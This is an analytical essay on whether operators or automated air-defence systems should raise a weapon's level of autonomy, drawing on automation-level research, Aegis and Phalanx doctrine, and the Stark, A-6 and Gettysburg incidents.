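# Who may raise a weapon's level of autonomy: the operator or the system

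## Who decides when a weapon becomes more autonomous

Many air-defence weapons can run in more than one mode. The mode determines which functions the machine performs and what it needs from its operator. In one mode, a person approves every shot (management by consent). In another, the machine selects targets and fires unless someone stops it in time (management by exception). Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns what a machine should be free to do within a given mode. A separate question is whether a person must switch the weapon to a more autonomous mode, or whether the weapon may switch itself once the threat or the operator's workload is high enough.

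In a hypothetical case, a warship's radar picks up four missiles flying low over the water, then three more from another direction. The defence system's current mode requires an operator to approve each engagement. He approves two quickly, then stops at a track that could be a missile or a stray aircraft. While he looks at it, the other requests pile up. The system already has a firing solution for every track. If it waits for him, a missile may hit the ship. If it switches itself to automatic, it will probably stop the missiles, but it may also shoot down an aircraft.

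An air defense system goes through several steps between the first radar contact and an intercept. Sensors detect an object, and the system builds a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed. An operator or the software then identifies the track as friendly, neutral or hostile and ranks it against the others. The last two steps, selecting the track as a target and engaging it with a weapon, are the contested ones. Few people object to a computer doing the tracking, partly because an operator can relabel a track and the next radar sweep may correct it. A hit on the wrong aircraft can't be undone, so people argue over engagement authority, the power to decide to fire at a particular target. However, a wrong identification earlier in the sequence can determine that decision before anyone makes it.

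Chu and Rouse, who were working on computer help for pilots in the late 1970s, already doubted in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation* that a computer should make the final judgement where a loss might be irreversible. For combat, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) went further and held that some oversight of lethal systems, with the ability to override them, will always be a human responsibility. It cites system safety, changes in the commander's goals, the risk of firing on one's own side, and events that the automation cannot handle. These reasons are practical and would lose some of their force if the machines got better, unlike an objection in principle to a machine deciding to kill.

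### Levels and stages of automation

A level of automation is how much of a task, or of one stage of it, the machine does without the person. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, not weapons. Prinzel (2003), *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, reprints a version that Sheridan published in 1987. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and one suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person. At level 8 it tells the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it.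 At level 10 it acts without reference to the person.

The ship in the example is at level 5. The disputed change would raise it to level 6 or 7, and most of the argument about weapon modes concerns levels 5 to 7.

A single number for a whole weapon hides differences between the stages of its work, though. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of the US Army's THAAD missile interceptor, which has fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, where a person keeps control over the action.

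Under an arrangement like that, a person still authorizes the shot but may be approving a choice that the machine has in effect already made. In a simulated battle that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, Rovira and colleagues asked people to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. Some participants got a list of possible pairings with the relevant distances and made their own choice. Others got a ranked list, the top three options, or a single best option. When the recommendations were right, people decided faster and more accurately than they did with plain information. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy dropped sharply, whatever form they took, but it did not drop for people who had only information. The drop was worse when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time, presumably because people had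 less reason to check it. The size of this laboratory effect may not carry over to a ship's operations room, but the experiment suggests that a weapon can take over much of the decision without leaving level 5.

Neither the levels nor the stages cover who sets the level. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) distinguishes responsibility from authority. Responsibility belongs to whoever answers for the outcome of a task. Authority is the level of control over how the task gets done, including who does it. When different parties hold them, one can end up answering for results that the other's choices have limited. For example, if a ship's defence system changed its own mode, the captain would answer for the shots, but the software would determine whether anyone reviewed them.

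### Three kinds of shift

The shift in the example could happen in three ways. In an operator-invoked shift, a person chooses the change at that time, as when the officer sees the queue growing and turns a switch. In a system-invoked shift, the machine both decides on the change and carries it out, as when the software detects that approvals are running late and goes to automatic. In a pre-authorised shift, the machine makes the change when a condition that a person set in advance is met. For example, the captain might order, before the ship enters a strait, that the system go automatic if more than five missiles are inbound at once. The measured condition that sets off a system-invoked or pre-authorised shift is its trigger.

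Much of the research on such shifts comes from aviation, where the machine takes over tasks such as monitoring and tracking. William Rouse made the basic argument for letting the machine start the change. In a 1988 passage that Prinzel quotes, he wrote that the aid would quite likely have to do so, rather than "the human whose excess task demands have created a situation requiring aiding". The person who most needs relief, like the operator on the ship, is badly placed to ask for it because asking is one more task.

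The US Navy paid for research to test adaptive automation in cockpits. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the programme's origins through Rouse to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, which reports on that work, defined adaptive automation by its ability to turn itself on or off with or without the operator's explicit consent. Mark Scerbo, writing in the mid-1990s, described the pilot and the system as sharing control over such changes. Later writers rely on a distinction Reinhard Oppermann drew in 1994, in which a system is adaptable if the human controls the changes and adaptive if the system does. The terms are still used loosely, and Feigh and colleagues discuss both kinds as adaptive systems, so a study of "adaptive automation"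 may not involve a machine that changes its own mode.

A shift in autonomy is called adaptable when the operator invokes it and adaptive when the system does. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put pre-authorised shifts under both terms. They define adaptable automation as letting the operator set conditions for automation decisions during mission planning and execution, so a pre-authorised shift counts as human control. But they also list "critical events" among the methods for invoking adaptive automation, which would make the same shift machine control. Their example is an aircraft that turns on all its defensive measures when a sudden attack begins, and they note that planners can tie such events to current tactics and doctrine before the mission.

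Both readings are plausible. The captain's order about five missiles closely resembles a standing order to a human crew, and nobody says that a gunner who follows a standing order has taken the decision away from the captain. The captain knew the waters and the enemy, chose the number, and can cancel the order. On the other hand, the machine judges whether her condition has been met. She authorised automatic fire against an attack by more than five missiles, so if the software counts five missiles and an aircraft as six missiles, it will fire in a situation she did not authorise.

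A human set the condition in nearly every system-invoked shift too, so that fact does little to distinguish a pre-authorised shift. In the system-invoked case, an engineer wrote the threshold into the software, perhaps years earlier and for ships in general. The captain's order and the engineer's threshold differ in degree, according to how recently the person set the condition, how much she knew about the situation in which it would apply, and how much interpretation the machine has to do. "More than five tracks closing faster than 250 metres per second" requires little interpretation. "A hostile attack is under way" requires a lot, and "the operator is overloaded" requires a judgement about a person. A pre-authorised shift is close to a human decision when its trigger is recent, specific and easily measured, but it is hard to tell from a system-invoked one when the trigger is vague and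 the authorisation is old.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that a trigger based on outside events works only for events that someone anticipated, and does not account for how well the operator is coping. The captain's rule would take the decision away from an operator who was managing six missiles well, and would not help one who had fallen behind with four.

The ten levels can describe a change of mode as well as a shot. The system can ask permission to go automatic (level 5), announce that it will go automatic unless overridden (level 6), or switch without giving the operator a say. Feigh and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Barnes and Grossman that made nearly the same distinction, between "executive logic", in which the human approves the adaptation, and "emergency logic", in which the automation acts on its own assessment without consent. If the system asks permission, the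 shift is still operator-invoked, but barely. The middle option, announcing the change and allowing an override, is weakest when the ship needs it most, because an operator who has fallen behind on approving engagements may well miss the notice about the mode too, and the system would then treat his silence as consent.

### Raising autonomy and lowering it

So far the shift has been toward more autonomy. Every such system also needs a way to reduce its autonomy, and the rule for reducing it can differ from the rule for raising it.

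Chu and Rouse built both into their flight simulator. A pilot flew a mapped route while watching six aircraft subsystems for events that needed attention. A computer could deal with those events as a backup, and a formula governed when it switched on:

N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c₆n₆

Here n is the number of events waiting in a subsystem and c is a weight for how serious it is to leave them waiting, so N measures how far behind the pilot is. The computer came on when N rose above a threshold M and went off when N fell below a lower threshold m. With a single threshold, the computer could switch on or off each time an event arrived or cleared. The best M depended on what else the pilot had to do. In simulations with the pilot busy about 70 percent of the time, the best M was 7 when events came slowly and the autopilot was flying, and 1 when they came fast and the pilot was flying by hand. In the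 experiment, with eight engineering students, computer help improved performance, and lowering the threshold when the autopilot failed cut delays further. In a journal article on the same approach, *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, Chu and Rouse (1979) describe the computer as accepting responsibility when workload is excessive and giving it up when workload is acceptable again.

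This is an attractive but misleading model for the ship. The number of unapproved engagements in the queue is a natural choice for N. But the simulator's computer made no errors, because its designers assumed none. Before acting, it flashed a symbol for up to four seconds so that the pilot could take the task himself, and he could override any of its decisions. Whether a weapon's computer would be free of error is in dispute, and an override after launch may come too late.

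Raising and lowering autonomy also carry different risks. A weapon that raises its autonomy when it should not may fire at something a person would have spared. If it lowers its autonomy at the wrong moment, it hands a queue of urgent decisions to someone who may not have been following them, and a missile may get through. Lowering looks safer if the aim is restraint in the use of force, so one could reasonably let a machine lower its own autonomy but not raise it. Feigh and colleagues describe a roughly similar design by Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, in which software classifies routine targets and switches modes when it has trouble identifying one, so that the operator can concentrate on the hard cases. On the ship, this design would send the operator the doubtful aircraft but not the obvious missiles.

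Lowering autonomy from time to time can also help operators stay attentive. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because attention slips and operators lose track of the situation. Still, Feigh and colleagues observe that researchers have written more about what should switch automation on than about how long it should stay on or what should switch it off, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents.

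### Speed and judgment

One argument for letting the system raise its own autonomy is that it saves time and relieves an operator who has too much to do. Automation that adjusts to the workload can provide this relief, at least in milder settings. In a study that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a computer aid for planning aircraft descents. The controllers had a lower workload, judged by their pupils and heart rate, when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time. But the aid only gave advice, and the controllers still made the decisions, so the result is much weaker support for a machine that changes whether it fires than for one that changes how much it helps.

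The other value is deliberate human judgment about a particular use of force, meaning that someone decides to attack this target now for a reason they could give afterwards. Operator-invoked shifts protect that judgment better, but they take time and attention because the operator has to manage the automation as well as the attack. System-invoked shifts save that effort but make the weapon harder to predict, which may leave the operator with more work than before. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo treat this as a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. That is right about performance, but it leaves out whether anyone has exercised judgment at all. Defenders of system-invoked shifts can reply that an operator approving his ninth engagement in a minute isn't exercising much judgment either. That is a fair reply, but it is also an argument for giving him fewer and harder decisions, which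 can be done without taking all of them away.

The paper's recommendations show how hard it is to reconcile operator control with crew protection. The paper advises that early adaptive systems leave decision authority with the operator, by asking permission or giving notice. It also accepts that specific tactical or safety responses may start without the crew's permission when the crew's protection is at stake. On the ship in the example, one change of mode would let the system both stop the missiles, which protects the crew, and fire on the unidentified aircraft, which is the kind of lethal decision the paper reserves for people.

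## Automatic firing modes that operators switch on in air and missile defence

Armed forces have had air-defence systems with automatic firing modes since the 1980s. Normally a person switches the mode on and the system then selects the targets. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) uses this order to distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. A person chooses a target or group of targets before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself after a person activates it. Work counts the US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot as autonomous weapons under human supervision because both have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators. He adds that both can return to human control quickly, which is especially important when friendly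 aircraft are in the defended airspace.

In either case, a person acts first. Systems differ greatly in how much that person can specify beforehand, and Aegis lets its crew specify more than most.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers. Its main radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A computer called Command and Decision governs how the radar and weapons respond to those targets. The crew controls that computer largely through doctrine statements, which are rules in software rather than doctrine in the usual sense of general guidance on how to fight.

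*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes these statements as if-then rules that an operator loads at a console. The "if" part can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, whether it is inbound and how close it will pass, its identity, its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. In an invented example, if an air track is inbound, lower than 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, and gives no friendly reply, the system engages it automatically. Operators also use the statements to manage the radar, according to the Navy training manual *Fire Control Systems*.

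The system applies rules of this kind to a track more than once. Bath (2020) explains in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* that identification doctrine specifies what further sensor evidence the ship needs to identify a target conclusively. The system then compares the track's identity, characteristics and motion with operational doctrine to decide whether to engage. An identification error in the first step therefore carries over into that decision.

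Four settings determine how much of an engagement the computer handles. Scharre watched a crew demonstrate them in a Navy simulator, and the descriptions below follow his account in *Army of None* (2018).

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do for a missile to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Work out the firing solution and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to engage and fire |
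| Auto SM | Handles more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Targets and fires at any track that meets the criteria | Nothing, if the weapons are already live |

The mode names are a little misleading, since a person must still fire the weapon in Auto SM. Semi-Auto and Auto SM are both at about level 5 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts after approval. Autonomy increases much more between Auto SM and Auto-Special, where the operator can only intervene to stop an engagement.

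On an Aegis ship, one statement can apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The captain can activate statements one at a time or in packages. The question of who may raise a weapon's autonomy is therefore harder to pose for Aegis than for a gun with a two-position switch, because the captain can raise autonomy against one kind of threat and leave it low against the rest.

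### Who writes the rules and who activates them

The work starts months before a ship deploys. Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre that a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the statements after studying the expected missions, the intelligence and the region. The captain approves the statements, and the crew tests them and checks how they overlap. Montgomery adds that crews should update them when the ship moves to another region, because the threats there will differ.

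Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this power to the tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the combat information centre, but only in writing. Once the doctrine statements exist, activating them takes seconds. Galluch said he would group the statements for a saturation attack, one with more incoming weapons than the operators can handle, so that a single button would activate them all.

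Ships do not normally sail with weapons doctrine active. Galluch had spent months at a time in the Gulf without activating it, and thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. He worried that a watch of ten or twelve people might miss some cruise missiles arriving from several directions while they were also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and shooting at patrol boats.

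This arrangement partly addresses Rouse's argument that an overloaded person is badly placed to ask for help. The sailor with the full queue does not have to ask, because the captain can see the raid building and activate the package for everyone. The captain can also do this before the first missile appears, while there is still time to think. But the captain is in the same room, fighting the same battle, and may be just as overloaded.

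### What happens to a track that meets the criteria

Suppose a captain has activated an Auto-Special statement for cruise missiles. If a new track meets every criterion in the statement, the system calculates a firing solution, chooses a weapon and launches it. Otherwise, the track is handled under whichever other statement or manual procedure covers it.

Automatic firing also depends on a keyed hardware control, the fire-inhibit switch. When the key is removed or set to red, the switch cuts off the launch voltage and no missile can leave the ship, whatever the computer has calculated. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live. When crews arrive in a new area, they use the switch to test their doctrine safely, letting the rules run against local traffic to see whether it would have triggered a launch.

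In the demonstration that Scharre watched, the crew took well under a minute to identify a simulated threat and fire at it manually. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. For Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered him to turn it, and the missile launched a few seconds later. The officer turned the key back to red right after the shot. In a final run, the crew let the computer fire, then pressed a button to destroy the missile it had launched while it was still in flight.

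Scharre took this as proof that the sailors had not surrendered their judgment to the machine. That seems right for a single track in a simulator, but it is less clear that crews could keep up the practice in the kind of attack Auto-Special is for. The switch disables all the ship's weapons at once, so turning it back to red after each launch would interrupt the defence against every other missile. In a real saturation attack the switch would presumably stay green, and the crew could stop a shot only if they noticed a problem in time to abort it.

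### A rule made in advance

An Auto-Special statement is a pre-authorised rule about engagements. The captain chooses the setting and the criteria, and the machine applies them to one track after another. Scharre describes this as predelegating the captain's decisions, and contrasts it with the Patriot of 2003, whose operators chose among a few modes whose rules designers had written years earlier. Aegis does well on the tests of a good standing order because the authorisation is recent, its author knows the region, and quantities like speed and altitude need little interpretation, though identity needs more.

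Under the rule, the ship cannot change its own mode. Aegis doctrine sets out what to do with a track, and a person decides when that doctrine comes into force. But the level of automation for a track can rise without anyone touching a control. Suppose a ship has Auto SM active for aircraft and Auto-Special active for cruise missiles. If the computer reclassifies a track from aircraft to missile, the track moves from a rule that requires approval to one that does not. The captain authorised both rules, but the computer's classification determines which one applies. Critics who accept Aegis but oppose weapons that switch their own mode have therefore already accepted something fairly close to such a weapon, although the switch is confined to a single target.

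Galluch was comfortable with this machinery, but the combat systems operators Montgomery interviewed were less so. They were unsure how the doctrine statements interacted inside the computer, and they knew that coastal clutter and a turbulent atmosphere can make a radar miss real objects or report ones that don't exist. They also held that the decision to use lethal force belonged to the commanding officer. Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately requires human action before engagement, through its doctrine statements and the fire-inhibit switch, so a system that could fire automatically under supervision waits for approval in practice. She considers this approach increasingly dangerous as anti-ship missiles get faster. Her interviews suggest, though, that one reason for it, apart from institutional caution, is that the people closest to the system doubt that it identifies tracks reliably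 enough.

The two accounts may both be accurate. Galluch had eighteen years of service before he took command, and he was showing the system to a visitor. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's review after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, told Scharre that Aegis crews have an unusual advantage because they use the system every day at sea and see how well they are doing. He doubted that the Army could match this with Patriot. If he is right, the safeguard in Aegis depends on crews who can write sound rules and know when to activate them, and it would be much weaker in an armed force that copied the software without the training.

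### Phalanx and weapons on land

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun and a ship's last defence. In 1987 it could fire 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. Its crew chooses between manual and automatic modes, which is a simpler choice than an Aegis captain has. In manual mode the radar can track an object and sound an alarm, but a person has to fire. In automatic mode the gun fires by itself at whatever its radar classifies as a threat.

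The reason for having such a gun behind the missiles is mathematical. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every weapon in a raid:

P = [1 − (1 − k)ᴸ]ᵀ

Here k is the chance that one layer of defence destroys one target, L is the number of layers and T is the number of incoming threats. With five threats and k at 0.8, a single layer stops the whole raid about 33 percent of the time, two layers 82 percent and three layers 96 percent. If a gun needs an operator to fire and none is there, the defence may in effect have one layer fewer. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, which Bath considers more likely when they use different technologies.

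Aircraft carriers and amphibious ships can put several layers of defence under one automatic setting. According to the Navy manual *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the Ship Self-Defense System either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the threat, launches decoys, or combines these. Jamming and decoys do not destroy a misidentified aircraft, so there is a case for automating them first.

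On land, the US Army's C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) system uses the Phalanx gun to protect bases. Its intended targets are easier to define than those of a ship's gun, because a mortar shell carries nobody and follows an arc that no helicopter would. However, friendly aircraft usually come and go above a base. Israel's Iron Dome fires missiles at rockets. Its computer first predicts where each rocket will land and excludes those heading for open ground. In the usual public descriptions, an operator then approves the launch. This is formally level 5, but the computer has already narrowed the choice of targets and the operator has very little time.

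The weapons also differ in how a person can stop them. An Aegis crew can withhold the key before launch and destroy the missile afterwards. A gun crew can hold fire or take the gun out of automatic mode, but cannot stop rounds already in the air. Because Phalanx engages at about a mile, its supervisor has to prevent a mistaken burst almost entirely by choosing when to switch on the automatic mode.

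### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire a weapon or use a countermeasure.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted) found that the crew had tracked the Mirage continuously. The tactical action officer and others on watch assumed that it would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and prepared to collect data for a routine report. The officer knew that the Mirage could carry Exocets, with a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, but gave little or no credence to the possibility that the pilot would use them. The Mirage turned toward the ship at thirty miles, less than five minutes before the missiles arrived. The weapons control officer's post was vacant, the technician who operated the Phalanx and a fire control radar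 had left on personal business, and the captain was in his cabin. The tactical action officer tried too late to raise the ship's readiness, and the Phalanx was still in stand-by when the missiles arrived.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew was switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded. He normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew placed the gun in "standby mode" at about 2108, roughly a minute before impact. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, and were troubled by the report that it had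 not. Either stand-by mode or a fault would explain the silence. None of these accounts puts the Phalanx in automatic mode.

Opinions also differed on whether Brindel's manual setting was a mistake. A 1987 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times defended it as correct under rules of engagement meant to avoid a diplomatic incident. Sharp's board blamed Brindel for letting the ship's readiness "disintegrate". It also held that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). In the same newspaper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel acknowledged deficiencies in the watch but said that radars and electronics had not worked as advertised.

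Brindel's general worry about automatic fire was reasonable, but it was a weak reason to keep the Phalanx out of automatic mode as the Mirage approached. The watch expected the jet to pass at 11 nautical miles, far outside the gun's range. In automatic mode, the gun would have endangered only what came very close to the ship, which might have included a friendly helicopter but not a jet passing at that distance. The crew could have protected themselves with little risk, but they did not because nobody believed the ship was in danger.

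This is the best evidence in these cases against leaving the change of mode entirely to people. The operators in the combat information centre misjudged the pilot's intentions. They were not overloaded, so an assistant that measured their workload would have had little reason to step in. Because of their misjudgment, they left the fire control radars unlocked, the decoy launchers unarmed until the last seconds and the gun in stand-by. The layers of defence were therefore not independent in the way Bath's formula assumes, since one error disabled several of them together.

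A trigger that did not depend on that belief might have helped. According to the Naval Institute's account, an electronic warfare technician heard the fighter's radar lock on to the ship, and lock on again as the pilot fired his second missile. A captain could have ordered in advance that the Phalanx go automatic on such a signal. How well this rule would have worked depends on how often Iraqi pilots locked on to American ships without firing, and on whether the gun was ready to respond. A full crew at its posts might also have been enough, and the board's findings imply a remedy closer to that.

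### The A-6 shootdown, 1996

Nine years later, a Phalanx shot down a friendly aircraft, as Brindel had feared. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri hit a US Navy A-6E Intruder that was towing a gunnery target. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem. The two navies suspended live firing by the ships.

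The Japanese investigation blamed human error. In The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), a spokesman said the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. The investigators also faulted the captain for not catching the mistake. Japan's naval chief ruled out a mechanical failure, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*.

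The officer's only error was giving the order to fire too early. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial record, puts the aircraft at 700 feet and 340 knots with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the target would have reached any given point about half a minute after the aircraft. The same order would have been correct once the target arrived, but the gun had no means of correcting the officer's timing.

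A Phalanx that had switched itself to automatic could also have fired on the plane, and sooner, because it identifies threats by their motion and a low aircraft approaching the ship looks much like one. The person who gave the order to fire was there to supply information the gun lacked, namely where the tow plane was, but he gave the order without it. A better sensor can supply some of that information. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that later versions of the Phalanx have infrared and optical cameras that help crews identify a target by sight.

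The inquiries blamed crews in both accidents, but the accidents support different precautions. The Stark accident supports a standing order to bring a short-range weapon to readiness when there is an external sign of attack, even if the watch thinks the aircraft is harmless. The A-6 shootdown supports a hold on fire until someone has confirmed where the friendly aircraft are. A ship could have both if readiness and permission to fire are separate controls, as the doctrine statements and the fire-inhibit switch are on Aegis. Two accidents are too few to show how often crews get either decision wrong.

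### Friendly fire in the Red Sea, 2024

The US Navy has had much more practice at missile defence since Houthi forces in Yemen began firing on ships in the Red Sea in 2023. Human control includes stopping a weapon as well as starting it, and one of the Navy's mistakes there concerns stopping. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired Standard Missile-2 interceptors at American jets from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the ship destroyed one F/A-18F and narrowly missed another, without deaths or major injuries.

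Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," and word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread. According to the Navy investigation quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain did not direct anyone to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of possible friendly fire.

That delay would matter in any Aegis setting, so the case is not evidence on whether automatic fire is safer than manual fire, but it does bear on how much weight to give the power to intervene. In Scharre's simulator, the crew aborted a missile within seconds because the captain had planned the abort and knew that the target was not real. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, someone first had to accept that the ship was attacking its own side. Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty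 years without another accident like the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner, and he credited their crews' tight control over the weapons. The crew of the Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, had the kind of authority he described but did not use it to stop firing in time, though nobody died.

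## Approving each engagement or only vetoing it

A delay in ordering a halt, like the one on the Gettysburg, can do more damage under management by exception than under management by consent, where each further shot needs approval.

Both terms come from cockpit research. Charles Billings, who studied aircraft automation at NASA, wrote that under management by consent, the automation pursues goals its manager has set but needs the manager's consent before starting each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the mission requires and does so unless the pilot objects. The flight computers of the early 1990s already worked this way for much of a flight.

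Both arrangements let the operator say yes or no, but they differ in what happens when he does nothing. He may be silent because he agrees, because he is still thinking, or because he never saw the message, and the system usually can't distinguish these cases. Under consent, the system doesn't act if he is silent, while under exception it does. In an airliner the wrong default often does little harm, since a late descent is usually easy to correct, but with a weapon either default can kill people.

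### Three tracks and eight seconds

Suppose a ship's system announces three tracks at once, with a veto window of eight seconds between its notice that it will act and the action. The operator needs five seconds to check a track, so when the window closes he has finished one and is three seconds into the next. The system then fires at the two tracks he has not finished checking if it is under management by exception, but not if it is under management by consent.

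Under consent, however, the two requests can stay open. The operator could finish the second check at ten seconds and the third at fifteen, and whether that is soon enough depends on how far away the missiles are and how fast they are moving. Under exception, whoever chose the length of the veto window set the deadline, and an answer at ten seconds comes too late to prevent the launch, although an Aegis crew could still try to destroy the interceptor in flight.

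A simple formula gives the number of tracks that the operators can check:

K = m × ⌊(W − d) / c⌋

Here W is the window, c is the time to check one track, m is the number of operators, and d is the time each operator needs to understand the situation before starting. The brackets mean rounding down, because an unfinished check does not count. K cannot exceed the number of tracks.

| Situation | Tracks checked | Tracks left unchecked |
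|---|---|---|
| 3 tracks, 8 seconds, 1 operator | 1 | 2 |
| 3 tracks, 10 seconds, 1 operator | 2 | 1 |
| 3 tracks, 15 seconds, 1 operator | 3 | 0 |
| 3 tracks, 8 seconds, 2 operators | 2 | 1 |
| 3 tracks, 8 seconds, 3 operators | 3 | 0 |
| 1 track, 8 seconds, 1 operator | 1 | 0 |
| 3 tracks, 8 seconds, 1 operator who needs 4 seconds to get his bearings | 0 | 3 |

Where the last column is zero, the operators have time to judge every track, so the choice between consent and exception matters much less. This makes longer windows attractive, including the legal minimum decision time that some people have proposed. But a defender can lengthen the window only by detecting the attack earlier or firing later.

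Extra operators increase the number of tracks checked only if they divide the tracks between them. A second check of the same track may add less than one would hope. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that a second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have much the same picture of the situation and the automation.

The time an operator needs to understand the situation is easy to overlook, and it can use up most of a short veto window, as it can for a driver who has to take back control of an automated car. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many uncrewed aircraft one person can control. Its predictions fell by up to 67 percent once the model included the time vehicles spend waiting for their operator, and most of that waiting came from operators losing track of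 the situation. Management by exception should shorten the queues because the system needs less input. Yet even in a highly automated system of this kind, lost awareness cut predicted capacity by 36 percent, for example from ten aircraft to about six. These percentages come from a model of vehicles and do not transfer to tracks on a radar screen, but they suggest that a veto window should allow more time than a fully alert operator needs.

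Which default is better for an unchecked track depends on what the track probably is. Let p be the probability that it is hostile, A the harm from shooting down an innocent aircraft, and M the harm to be expected from leaving a missile to the ship's other defences. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and holding fire has an expected cost of pM, so firing is better when

p > A / (A + M)

If shooting down the aircraft would be nine times as bad as leaving the missile, p has to exceed 0.9. A fast, low track might pass that test easily over an empty stretch of ocean in wartime, but not near a busy airport. Nobody can put reliable numbers on A and M, and some people would refuse to trade one against the other. Still, the formula helps explain why an Aegis captain might want automatic fire for cruise missiles and approval for aircraft.

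The order in which the operator checks the tracks also matters. If two of the three tracks are obvious missiles and the third might be an airliner, then under exception he should check the doubtful one first. Eight seconds are enough for that, and the system fires at the other two. If he starts with an obvious missile, the system fires at the possible airliner before he has judged it. A display that marks the doubtful track would therefore help a lot. In an MIT experiment on controlling several uncrewed aircraft, operators without a visual indication of uncertainty tended to treat all probabilities alike.

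An operator can also work around the default, which applies only when he doesn't respond. Pressing a button takes much less than five seconds, so under management by exception he could veto every track he hasn't had time to check, and the system would then work like management by consent. Under management by consent, he could approve every unchecked track, which would make it work like management by exception.

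### What pilots prefer and what they miss

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation in *Automation management strategies* (2000). The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference moved toward exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. In an attack by many missiles, extreme time pressure and workload would favour exception, but few tasks are more critical than deciding whether to fire, and that favours consent.

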